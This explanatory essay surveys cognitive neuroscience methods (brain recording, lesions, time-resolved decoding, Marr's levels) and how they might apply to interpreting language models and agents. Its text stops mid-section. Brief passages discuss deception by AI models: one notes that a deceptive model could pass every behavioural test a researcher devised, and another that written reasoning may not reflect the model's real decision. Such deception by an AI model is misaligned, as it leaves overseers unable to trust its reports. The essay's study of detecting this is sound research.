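# Cognitive neuroscience as a template for studying AI agents: following reasoning over time

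## What brain researchers record over time, and what an AI agent lets them record

Cognitive neuroscience is the study of how brain activity produces perception, memory, language and decisions. Much of it concerns the order in which the brain works things out and when a decision becomes final. Researchers record brain activity while people or animals perform a task, try to read the content of a thought from the recording, disturb the activity to see what changes, and time the behaviour. People who study artificial neural networks have begun to apply the same approach to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to agents, AI models that pursue a task over several steps by choosing actions and receiving their results. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argued that the two fields share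 aims and methods and differ, in principle, only in that one studies software, which is much easier to inspect than a brain.

Brain researchers can simply put milliseconds on the time axis, but for an AI model it is unclear what belongs on that axis.

### Recording and disturbing a brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that this activity produces. Both track changes on a scale of milliseconds. The EEG signal comes from tens of thousands of neurons active at once, mostly near the surface of the brain (Williams and Henson, 2018, *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*). The skull and fluid blur the electrical signal, so EEG locates its source only roughly. MEG has less of this blurring and locates the source to within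 a few centimetres, but its sensors miss currents that point straight out of the head.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects neural activity indirectly, by measuring how active neurons change the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood around them. It covers the whole brain, including deep structures, with a precision of a few millimetres. However, according to Williams and Henson, it can separate only changes that are about a second or more apart, and a person can recognise a word and begin to answer in less time than that.

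Recording from single neurons requires electrodes inside the tissue. In one of the largest efforts so far, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), twelve laboratories inserted 699 probes into 139 mice and covered 279 brain areas. They picked up 621,733 signals, of which 75,708 passed tests for coming from a single well-isolated neuron. In humans, such recordings are possible mainly during surgery. In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) recorded 272 neurons in five awake patients and aligned the neurons' activity with speech to the millisecond. Nearly half of these neurons carried information about the sounds of a word in the half-second before the patient said it. Electrodes laid on the surface of the cortex don't have to enter the tissue, but each one sums the activity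 of thousands of neurons, according to *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*. Surgeons also place them where the patient's treatment requires, which may not be where the experimenter would like them.

All of these methods record activity, but activity that accompanies a thought may be only a by-product of it. A stricter test is to disturb the activity. Lesion studies use damage that has already happened, such as from a stroke. If patients with damage in one place lose one ability and keep the others, that place probably matters for that ability. But researchers can't choose the size of the damage, and it is always present, so it gives little information about timing. Transcranial magnetic stimulation gives much better information about timing. A coil held to the head produces a magnetic pulse that rises and falls within a millisecond and drives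 current through 2 to 4 square centimetres of tissue near the surface. Rothwell's *Transcranial brain stimulation* (2018) explains how the pulse disrupts whatever the area is doing, an effect known as a "virtual lesion". The visual cortex processes a brief flash some 60 milliseconds after it appears, and a pulse at about that moment can stop a person from seeing the flash. In another experiment, pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading in people blind from birth, but did not affect sighted people reading raised letters by touch. Scans had already shown activity in the blind readers' visual cortex, and the disruption showed that this activity helped them read.

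### From tokens to an agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes this vector through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for a given token at a given layer is its hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state; it adds an update. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes this as

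xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

where x stands for the hidden states of all tokens in the text, l counts the layers, and f is the computation that the layer learned in training. Part of f is attention, through which a token draws on the tokens before it.

At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state encodes little more than which token this is. At the top, one fixed matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The program converts these scores into probabilities, draws a token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. Then the whole stack runs again.

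Many models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models specifically to do this at length. The text has a mechanical use. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that a result reached deep in the stack becomes one or more output tokens, which then enter again at the bottom, where every layer can work on them. (A transformer is the type of network described here, and nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives.)

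An agent is such a model run in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, carries out the commands it writes, and appends the results to the text. Each cycle of reading, reasoning, acting and getting a result is called a turn. The agent's memory is mainly this growing text, though in long tasks it may also keep notes in files and reread them later. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same throughout.

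For a concrete case, imagine an agent built on a model with 40 layers. A user asks it to find out why a web shop charges for delivery twice. The agent opens the relevant file, deletes a duplicated line, runs the shop's tests and reports back. The run takes three turns and 600 tokens:

| Turn | Text from outside (tokens) | Text the model writes (tokens) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request (60), contents of the file (140) | reasoning (80), command to open the file (20) | 300 |
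| 2 | test report (10) | reasoning (110), edit and command to run the tests (40) | 160 |
| 3 | none | reasoning (90), answer to the user (50) | 140 |

### Four candidates for time

If a researcher finds that the agent "knew early" which line was at fault, "early" could mean at a low layer, at an early token, in the first turn or within two seconds. Farid distinguishes three clocks in a language model: layers, training steps and generated tokens. Training corresponds to a brain's learning over months or years, and it doesn't apply here because the weights don't change during a run. An agent's run can also be measured in turns and, like any model's, in elapsed time.

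Depth is the finest of the four. Each of the 600 tokens passes through layers 1 to 40 in order, so a researcher who feeds the finished text back into the model obtains 24,000 hidden states. The natural counterpart in a brain is the fraction of a second after a word or picture arrives, and there is decent evidence for this match. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used MEG recordings of three people listening to ten hours of audiobooks to find when brain activity most resembled each of nine layers. Deeper layers matched later activity, with a correlation of 0.99 when averaged over nine models. Untrained models did not show the pattern. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes on the cortex and found that the match depended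 on the brain region. The correlation was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language region, but there was no clear order in a region close to the auditory cortex.

These correlations concern order and don't show how much brain time each layer corresponds to. In a vision study, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), each extra layer that a 24-layer model needed to settle on the right answer was associated with about 31 milliseconds more human response time. Even the fastest group of human answers took over three seconds on average, so at that rate all 24 layers would account for less than a quarter of the response time. The 40-layer model also runs every token through all its layers, however hard the problem, whereas a person can spend longer on a difficult one. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke,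 2025) gets around this by finding the layer at which the model begins to prefer the correct answer for good and treating that layer number as its time to decision. *The Ignition Index* (2026) still calls layer depth an imperfect stand-in for processing time, partly because a standard transformer has no loops through which activity could reverberate.

Position in the token sequence runs from 1 to 600. For the 390 tokens that the model writes, position gives the order in which they were produced, since the program must draw token 350 before token 351. This order could correspond to successive words in speech or successive steps in silent reasoning. For the 210 tokens that come from outside, position gives only their order in the text. The model can process the 140 tokens of the file in parallel in a single pass, with each token depending only on those before it, whereas a human listener has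 to hear the words one after another.

The parallel with human writing is also limited. Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, recorded 35 skilled typists. A key press lasted about a tenth of a second, but the researchers could read the letter from brain activity from nearly half a second before the press until more than 0.6 seconds after the release. At a single instant, they could read up to five successive letters. The typist's brain is still processing one letter while it prepares the next few, whereas a model finishes all 40 layers for one token before it starts on the next, even if its hidden states already contain hints of later words. Both systems must still keep neighbouring items from interfering with each other, and *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) proposes that they do so similarly, by representing successive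 items along nearly perpendicular directions.

The three turns are the coarsest unit, and they most resemble the trials of a laboratory experiment. In Meshulam and colleagues' experiment, a mouse saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen, turned a wheel to centre it, and got either water or a burst of noise. The pattern appeared more often on one side for 20 to 100 trials, then more often on the other without any signal, and the mice needed about 5 to 10 trials to adjust. A researcher can't see a change like that within a single trial. An agent's switch from looking for a fault to repairing it likewise happens between turns. But the mice did 645 similar trials in an average session, which a researcher can average over. Our agent's three turns all differ and each depends on the one before, so averaging requires running the whole task many times.

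Brain recordings and response times measure clock time directly. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) converts tokens to clock time by multiplying the number of tokens by the seconds per token, with separate rates for input and output. If the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds, its 390 tokens take 7.8 seconds. If the tests then take 30 seconds and return a report of 10 tokens, that input took 3 seconds per token, 150 times as long as each written token. The model computes nothing during those 30 seconds, so its hidden states don't change, whereas a person waiting for the same tests would go on thinking or get bored. The paper's hypothesis is that language models infer elapsed time from the amount of text, in which case they should judge a half-minute that adds only ten tokens to be very short. Faster chips would also reduce the 7.8 seconds without changing the computation.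 For most comparisons with human effort, it therefore makes more sense to count layers or tokens than to measure the model's clock time.

### What the researcher gains and what is lost

Researchers can record every artificial neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like. This is the largest advantage over studying brains, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah opens *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) with it. The 24,000 hidden states of the invented run are a complete record, free of sensor noise, while the 75,708 well-isolated neurons of the mouse project are a sample from brains that each contain tens of millions.

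Neuroscientists interpret such recordings by decoding them. They train a classifier to identify what a person saw, heard or intended from a pattern of brain activity, then test it on new data. The equivalent for an AI model is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the model's hidden states, such as whether the agent has located the duplicated line. Williams and Henson warn that successful decoding does not show that the brain uses the information, and the same warning applies to probes.

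Researchers can also repeat an AI agent's run exactly, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Randomness enters the run when the model draws each next token, so they can replay the run by fixing those draws. They must also store the tool results, because a web page may have changed by the second run. Brain researchers have no comparable method. Rothwell reports that the effect of stimulation depends on what the brain is doing at that moment and varies from day to day in the same person.

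Replay makes interventions much cleaner. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states to change what the model does. Ablation, the counterpart of a lesion, removes a component or a representation to see which abilities suffer. A researcher can do either at layer 22 of token 350, leave everything before that point identical, and compare the continuations with and without the intervention. Anthropic's researchers can even swap two concepts within one hidden state without changing the rest of it, whereas a magnetic pulse hits several square centimetres of cortex. These methods require access to the model's weights, which the companies with the most capable models rarely share, so outsiders mostly work on open models.

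Researchers who study AI agents lose the anatomical map that brain researchers start with. Khanna and colleagues could record from a part of the frontal lobe that earlier work had already tied to planning words. Evolution and development put similar functions in roughly similar places from one person to the next, so knowing the region gives a first idea of what its neurons might be doing. The layers of a transformer mostly share one design and acquire their functions in training. Vilas and colleagues add that evolutionary explanations do not carry over easily to artificial systems. I would not rank this loss highest, though, because the map can mislead. The mouse project's researchers note that regions chosen from anatomy and earlier recordings can sometimes be silenced with little effect on behaviour.

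The different way of keeping the past seems to me the more serious problem.

A brain carries the past forward in its present state, as does a recurrent network, an older design that filters information as it arrives. A transformer instead keeps its whole history and retrieves information from it as needed. If an agent read a file at token 200, the hidden state at token 500 may contain no trace of the file, even though the model can still retrieve its contents. A probe that finds no trace at token 500 therefore doesn't show that the agent has forgotten the file.

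A model can also lose track of its current state even when all its earlier text is available. Mozer and colleagues asked a version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies, although its earlier answers were still in the text. They trace such failures to the direction in which information flows. Each update of a running state has to build on the previous one, and in a transformer each update moves the state to a deeper layer. If the agent works out at layer 30 which line is at fault, the layers below 30 cannot use that conclusion at any later token unless the model writes it down.

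## The arguments for and against borrowing from cognitive neuroscience

Brains and transformers retain past information differently, which is an obvious reason to doubt that neuroscience can help much in studying language models. How much this difference matters depends on what researchers want to borrow. For decades AI researchers borrowed designs from the brain, whereas the recent proposals, mostly from 2022 and later, are to borrow neuroscience's methods of investigation, along with warnings about how those methods have gone wrong.

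### From borrowed designs to borrowed methods

The classic example of borrowing from neuroscience is in vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of cell in the visual cortex, and about four decades ago Kunihiko Fukushima built a network, the Neocognitron, as an explicit model of them. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, calls the Neocognitron the grandparent of modern image-recognition networks. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) lists further examples, but one is doubtful. Wolfram Schultz discovered that certain dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward, and a learning algorithm by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto uses the same quantity. But the paper itself says that Sutton and Barto had arrived at it independently.

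Researchers disagree about whether AI still borrows from neuroscience. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and asked for more investment in research that joins the two. Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience, because building intelligent machines became a discipline with its own aims. Duarte's citation analysis suggests that neuroscience borrows mostly tools from AI, while AI borrows mostly classical concepts from neuroscience. A commentary listed by The Transmitter objects that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence. That is plausible, since people stop citing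 the origin of an idea once it becomes textbook knowledge. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, found that the two fields are still growing together, especially in research on neurodegenerative disease, but that AI tools rarely spread from one subfield of neuroscience to another.

David Sussillo, one of Zador's co-authors, is a computational neuroscientist who has worked on both sides of the split between neuroscience and AI, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and an academic appointment at Stanford. In an October interview, The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), he discussed the fields' common roots, how they diverged and where they might still meet. Momennejad attributes part of the divergence to the fashion for ever-larger models and to companies'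 incentives to solve engineering problems.

A few other researchers work in both neuroscience and AI. Kim Stachenfeld is at Google DeepMind and Columbia University, according to The Transmitter. Martina Vilas, whose framework for interpreting AI models was mentioned earlier, belongs to a neuroscience institute and a computer science department in Frankfurt. Grace Lindsay, a professor of psychology and data science at New York University, contributed a lot to the idea of sharing methods between the two fields.

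Lindsay first proposed applying neuroscience's tools to artificial networks for the benefit of neuroscience. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), she argued that neuroscientists had little evidence that their standard analysis tools reveal how a neural system works. Researchers can test a tool by applying it to an artificial network's activity, deriving a hypothesis about how the network does its task, and then manipulating the network to see whether the hypothesis predicts the result. If it doesn't, the tool has produced only a plausible story. Such experiments are often infeasible in a brain.

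By March 2023, neuroscience and AI research were borrowing from each other. At a workshop on AI in New York, speakers discussed ablation and probing much as neuroscientists discuss lesions and electrodes, and Lindsay proposed a merged science called "neural systems understanding". The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes the meeting. Later that year, in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Lindsay and David Bau of Northeastern University asked what combining the fields would reveal about artificial networks, brains and, most importantly, the tools used to study them.

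### Likeness, methods and mistakes

Advocates of borrowing from cognitive neuroscience often conflate three claims: that models resemble brains, that the same methods work on both, and that AI researchers can learn from neuroscience's past mistakes.

There is evidence that artificial neural networks resemble brains, but it is hard to interpret. Around 2014, neuroscientists found that networks trained only to recognise images could predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Momennejad points out that the same networks misclassify pictures after changes too slight for a person to notice. Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT later found that language models, GPT-2 in particular, could predict brain activity in people reading or hearing sentences.

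Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, explains how such a match can mislead. Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in brain regions that process the sounds of speech. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so a model that encodes the number of letters can predict activity in a brain region that tracks the number of sounds. When Toneva's group disrupted the model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. The same caution applies to the match between layer order and brain timing that Raugel and colleagues found, because a model and a brain can both track some property of the text without processing it in the same way.

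The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists still disagree about how much a good prediction explains. In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) argues that transformers deserve attention as possible models of the brain because nothing else performs so well at language and reasoning. That performance is a good reason to investigate whether transformers resemble the brain, but it isn't enough to show that they do.

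Brains and AI agents don't have to think alike for the same methods to be useful on both. Lindsay asks the reader to imagine two animals of different species performing the same task. A useful method of analysis should work on both, and it might reveal that they solve the task differently. Researchers normally find out that two systems differ by analysing them in the same way. A method does need data that satisfy its assumptions, though. One that assumes everything a system remembers is present in its current state will go wrong on a transformer, however brain-like the transformer is in other respects. Lindsay does think that broad similarities, such as many simple units working in parallel, make the tools more likely to carry over, but that is a much weaker requirement than a shared way of thinking.

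Learning from neuroscience's mistakes requires even less similarity between brains and AI systems. Suppose a researcher damages one part of a system, sees an ability disappear, and concludes that this part produces the ability. That inference is equally weak for a brain, a language model or a car, because the part might only have supplied something that the real mechanism needed.

The resemblance matters more to people who want to copy the brain. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, present humans as an attractive model for safe AI because they are the only known agents with general intelligence, cope with unfamiliar conditions and explore the world safely. If the aim is to find out what gives people these qualities and build it into machines, it matters whether a mechanism that works in a brain would also work in a very different kind of network. Momennejad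 warns that reproducing human behaviour, matching the brain or solving an engineering problem doesn't guarantee success at the other two.

### Why finding the part is not enough

Vilas and colleagues give the most detailed account of what AI researchers can learn from neuroscience's mistakes. Their main complaint is that researchers often find the part of a model that affects a behaviour and treat this as an explanation. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood what each one contributes only after working out the steps the task requires. In language models, one group located the layers that carry a fact, then found that intervening there did not reliably edit the fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that a step-by-step account of how the model recalls facts would have led to a better prediction.

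A related mistake is to choose the unit of analysis out of habit. Many researchers looked for meaning in single artificial neurons until evidence suggested that models often store a concept as a direction across many neurons. Neuroscientists studying how listeners segment speech made progress when they set aside the wiring of individual circuits and looked at rhythms across groups of neurons. They chose this level because they already believed that segmentation was one of the steps in processing speech.

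Working up from the smallest parts has the same problem. Researchers began large projects to map the brain's connections in the hope that regularities in the wiring would reveal how the brain thinks. Vilas and colleagues quote the verdict that these projects "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason was that circuits and mental functions rarely match one to one. Another was that the researchers still had to decide what to measure, and so relied on unexamined assumptions. The same could happen to AI researchers who study the parts of a small model and trust that their results will hold for a large one.

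### Marr's three levels

The remedy that Vilas and colleagues recommend goes back to the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, reached the same recommendation independently, with Lindsay as one of the senior authors. They illustrate the levels with a cash register and then apply them to deception by an AI model:

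| Level | Cash register | Deception by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (Marr's "computational" level) | It adds numbers. | What counts as lying for a model, and what function does it serve? |
| Algorithm and representation | It stores decimal digits, adds them column by column and carries. | How does the model represent the truth and the intention to deceive, and how do these combine? |
| Implementation | Gears or electronic circuits do the work. | Which layers or units carry out the steps? |

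To add 89 and 12, a decimal register adds 9 and 2, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 8, 1 and the carried 1, and shows 101. A binary register adds 1011001 and 0001100, gets 1100101, and also shows 101. Both registers have the same goal and give the same answer, so you can't tell from any list of correct sums which algorithm a register uses.

A lesion can show whether an adding machine works in decimal or binary. If the part that carries fails, the decimal register shows 91 and the binary one shows 85 for the same sum. But only someone who has already thought of both algorithms can make sense of these errors. A technician who notes only that damage to this part causes wrong sums has learned that the part matters for addition, but not how the machine adds.

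He and colleagues observe that research on deception in AI models has concentrated on implementation, and that what the behaviour is for has received the least attention. They advise that each study should state which level its main claim belongs to. "This model completes sentences grammatically", "it finds the subject first and then matches the verb" and "these neurons encode the number of the subject" are claims at different levels and need different evidence.

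Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, think that research on deep learning is ready for the change psychology went through in the 1960s. Behaviourism, the dominant school of the 1950s, tried to explain people entirely through stimulus and response. It couldn't account for language learning or working memory, and psychologists turned to mental representations and the processes that operate on them. Davies and Khakzar also ask researchers to separate the question of what information a model represents from the question of what operations it performs on that information. Until someone answers both, applying Marr's middle level to a trained network is trivial, because one can say only that the representations are vectors and the algorithm is whatever the network computes.

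### Algorithms and behaviour

By 2025 some researchers thought the middle level was still getting too little attention. In *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) criticise interpretability research for exploring small circuits without clear hypotheses. They want researchers to start from a task for which computer science already offers several solutions. For instance, a model could find a route through a network of connected points by checking all the nearest points before going further, or by following one path to its end before trying another. These algorithms visit the points in different orders, so researchers can look for signs of each in the model's attention and hidden states.

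The weakness of this plan is that the model may use none of the textbook methods. Eberle and colleagues allow for one such case, in which the model has compressed frequently used routines into a learned shortcut and no longer searches. Lindsay argues more generally that networks could implement a vast and mostly unexplored range of algorithms, and that researchers using methods designed around familiar answers will tend to find those answers.

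A different criticism came from philosophy. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, model their argument on that of the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that neuroscience can't explain how the brain produces behaviour without first studying the behaviour carefully. One of their examples is the tiny worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. Another example, taken from Marr, is that someone who wants to understand how birds fly should study aerodynamics before the material of feathers.

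Friedman and Duede apply this to the search for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. Researchers usually list the properties that a belief should have and look for an internal state that has them. To find out whether a model represents truth, they train a probe on its hidden states for sentences labelled true or false. One well-known probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on sentences containing a negation. Later probes did better, but even a probe that sorts the sentences correctly may be detecting "widely believed by experts" instead of "true", because the two labels agree on most sentences.

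Friedman and Duede mainly worry that a probe can't distinguish a belief from what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide what the lawyer says, and both have to be fairly consistent. They differ when circumstances change, since a belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. An observer therefore has to watch the lawyer in several situations to tell which state it is. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to test models across many contexts, with different stakes and different evidence, and combine those tests with tools that examine the models' internals.

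For example, suppose a probe on the web-shop agent reads "this line is the fault" just before the agent deletes the duplicated line. The agent might have identified the fault, or it might treat every duplicate as a fault. Testing it on a second file with a harmless duplicate would distinguish these explanations, but the researcher would think of that test only after asking what the agent might be doing.

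This argument is convincing about where research should begin, but it doesn't show that probes can't work. Friedman and Duede treat designing data that could separate belief from acceptance as a separate research task, and someone who had such data could train a probe on it. Deception is also a problem for a programme that studies behaviour first, because a competent deceiver would behave like an honest system in every situation the researcher thought to test. The argument isn't a return to behaviourism, because Krakauer and colleagues want to know what to look for inside the mind, whereas behaviourists thought they could do without studying it.

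Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist at Google DeepMind, writes in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* that specific insights about natural intelligence have rarely helped his work. He finds it more useful to know how to design a good experiment, rule out other explanations and analyse messy behavioural data.

One of his examples is a study by his colleague Stephanie Chan, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody trained them specifically to do this. Chan suspected that this ability comes from two properties of ordinary text. Most words are rare, and a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear there again. Without assuming anything about brains, she built artificial datasets in which she could vary both properties and trained new models on them. The two properties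 together were enough to produce the ability, apparently because a model trained on too many rare items to memorise does better by learning from the surrounding text.

Lampinen also reports that moving between Marr's levels is difficult. Models tend to represent simple or common features more strongly than complex or rare ones, even when both matter equally to the computation. Popular analysis methods treat the strongest signals as the most important, so they can misrepresent what the system is doing.

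Toneva's proposal goes in the opposite direction, from AI to neuroscience. Toneva argues that neuroscientists should treat a language model as they treat a mouse or a fruit fly, as a complex system that they did not design and have to investigate before they can learn anything from it. If the model doesn't resemble the brain enough, they can train it further on brain recordings. Toneva reports that models tuned this way predict brain activity for new people and new stories. Toneva thus measures resemblance and tries to improve it, and the methods for looking inside the model come first.

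### The sceptics' case

The most damaging objection is that neuroscience has not yet explained the brain with these tools, so AI researchers would be borrowing from a field that is stuck. Much of the evidence comes from Lindsay, who told the New York workshop that her own field "is not delivering" after more than a hundred years. It still has no general theory of the brain, and better recordings have not obviously changed this. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) looks back on a decade of large projects and finds that the analysis tools have changed little, with one conspicuous exception.

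There is also direct evidence that some tools mislead. For decades neuroscientists assumed that a neuron that responds strongly to one kind of object helps to recognise it. Lindsay's group found such neurons in an image-recognition network, traced the flow of information through it, and found that the neurons had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify objects. Another study, which Lindsay cites, found that a standard way of comparing two systems' representations is sensitive to features that don't affect a network's function. She also mentions the well-known attempt to understand a microprocessor with neuroscience's methods as a reason for concern.

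Some sceptics go further and doubt that a short, readable explanation of a trained network or a brain exists. They consider both too tangled to summarise, and think researchers should describe the architecture, the goal of training and the learning rule instead of trying to explain the finished mechanism.

Others object to the comparison itself. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* stresses that computers, unlike brains, run in discrete steps and can be paused or run at different speeds. Anna Bavaresco, in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026), argues against using the vocabulary of neuroscience and cognitive science for generative AI. The argument is stronger against "thinking", which suggests a conclusion about the model before anyone has tested it, than against "ablation", which names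 something the researcher does.

Most of the objections to the comparison challenge the claim that artificial networks resemble brains. The tools' poor record is harder to answer. Lindsay replies that nobody knows why the tools have failed. A researcher studying a brain can always blame a region that the electrodes missed, but in an artificial network only the tool or the question can be at fault. This is a good reason for neuroscientists to test the tools on artificial networks. It is less useful to someone who has to decide whether to trust an agent, though it helps to know which readings to ignore. Some critics doubt that any explanation exists, and Lindsay answers that there should at least be some description shorter than a list of every weight and activity value. If there isn't, Lindsay argues, neuroscientists need to know that too.

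Borrowing from neuroscience has also had successes. Katharina Dobs, a psychologist at Justus Liebig University Giessen, trained one network both to identify 450 types of object and to name 1,700 celebrities from their faces. When she and her team lesioned some of its units, the network got worse at recognising faces but not objects, and lesioning others did the reverse. The network had developed specialised parts without anyone building them in. As a check, the team trained a network on food, for which there was no known specialised area in the human visual cortex. They expected to find no such division, but they did find one. Other groups have since discovered areas specialised for food in the human brain. The lesions had therefore revealed something in the network that nobody had yet seen in people, although one such case doesn't vindicate the method.

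Lampinen's examples suggest another reply, that AI researchers can borrow careful experimental design without adopting the tools that have done badly. Researchers still disagree about how simple the experiments should be. A speaker at a National Academies event, who had serious criticisms of neuroscience's contribution to AI, said that both fields lack a complete theory of how neural networks learn and represent things, and recommended starting with toy networks and moving on to more complex ones. Vilas and colleagues see a risk in this approach, because what holds in a toy network may not hold in the large models that people use.

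## Reading a model's answer from its activity before the answer is written

In 2026 several groups used decoding to find out whether a language model settles on its answer before it writes any reasoning, while it is writing, or only at the end. This matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check its behaviour, because reasoning written after a decision may not explain that decision. The groups reached different conclusions, partly because they gave their models different tasks and partly because a probe can succeed for more than one reason.

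### Decoding one moment at a time

Time-resolved decoding shows when brain activity distinguishes one kind of stimulus from another. For example, a person might see a face on some trials and a house on others while MEG sensors record their brain activity. A researcher trains a classifier to tell face trials from house trials using the readings taken 100 milliseconds after each picture appears, then tests it on trials it hasn't seen. The researcher repeats this with a new classifier at 200 milliseconds, 300 milliseconds, and so on. Plotting the classifiers' accuracy over time gives a curve that shows when brain activity distinguishes faces from houses.

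The curve doesn't show whether the brain keeps using the same pattern of activity. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) described a way to find out, called temporal generalization. Researchers test each classifier at every moment, including the one it was trained on. If a classifier trained at 100 milliseconds still works at 400, the pattern it learned has either lasted or come back.

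They recommend scoring the classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC). In this example, the AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen face trial a higher "face" score than a randomly chosen house trial. A perfect classifier scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a classifier that tends to rank houses above faces scores below 0.5. The percentage of correct answers can mislead because a classifier tested at a different moment from the one it was trained on may put every trial in the same category.

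Here are invented results for a stable code:

| Trained at | Tested at 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 200 ms | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 300 ms | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 400 ms | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

And for a changing one:

| Trained at | Tested at 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
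| 200 ms | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 300 ms | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 400 ms | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Time-resolved decoding gives only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which is 0.80 throughout in both tables, so only the other cells differ between the two codes. With a stable code, every classifier works at every moment, and the high scores fill a square. Each classifier soon stops working when the code changes, because the information is always present but moves through a series of patterns.

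Both shapes occur in real brains. When people heard four identical sounds followed by a different one, King and Dehaene could decode the difference from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the last sound, but each classifier worked only briefly. The later response to a rare melody produced a square. In other experiments, some classifiers scored below chance at a later moment, as if the pattern had come back with its sign reversed, and this was still unexplained in 2014.

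### From typists to the layers of a model

In the typing study by Zhang and colleagues, brain activity before a person typed a word carried information first about the context, then about the word, then its syllables and finally its letters. The first syllable could be read from the activity about half a second before the first key press, and the first letter about 0.2 seconds before it.

All four levels produced diagonal matrices. A letter was readable for 1.1 seconds in total, but the decoder trained at the moment of the key press worked for only 0.28 seconds. At the context level, the figures were 3 seconds and 0.78 seconds, so the code changed more slowly. The changing code explains how the brain can hold several letters at once. By the time the next letter is encoded in a given pattern, the previous letter is encoded in another. The signal is faint, however. At best, letter decoding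 beat the baseline by about 8 percentage points with MEG and by less than 2 with EEG.

In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a language model, with layers in place of milliseconds. They used Greek, whose case endings mark who does what, so "Anna saw the dog" and "saw Anna the dog" mean the same thing. Each of their 128 test sentences contained a relative clause in either the usual or the verb-first order. They trained probes to tell the two orders apart in Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek-English model with 32 layers.

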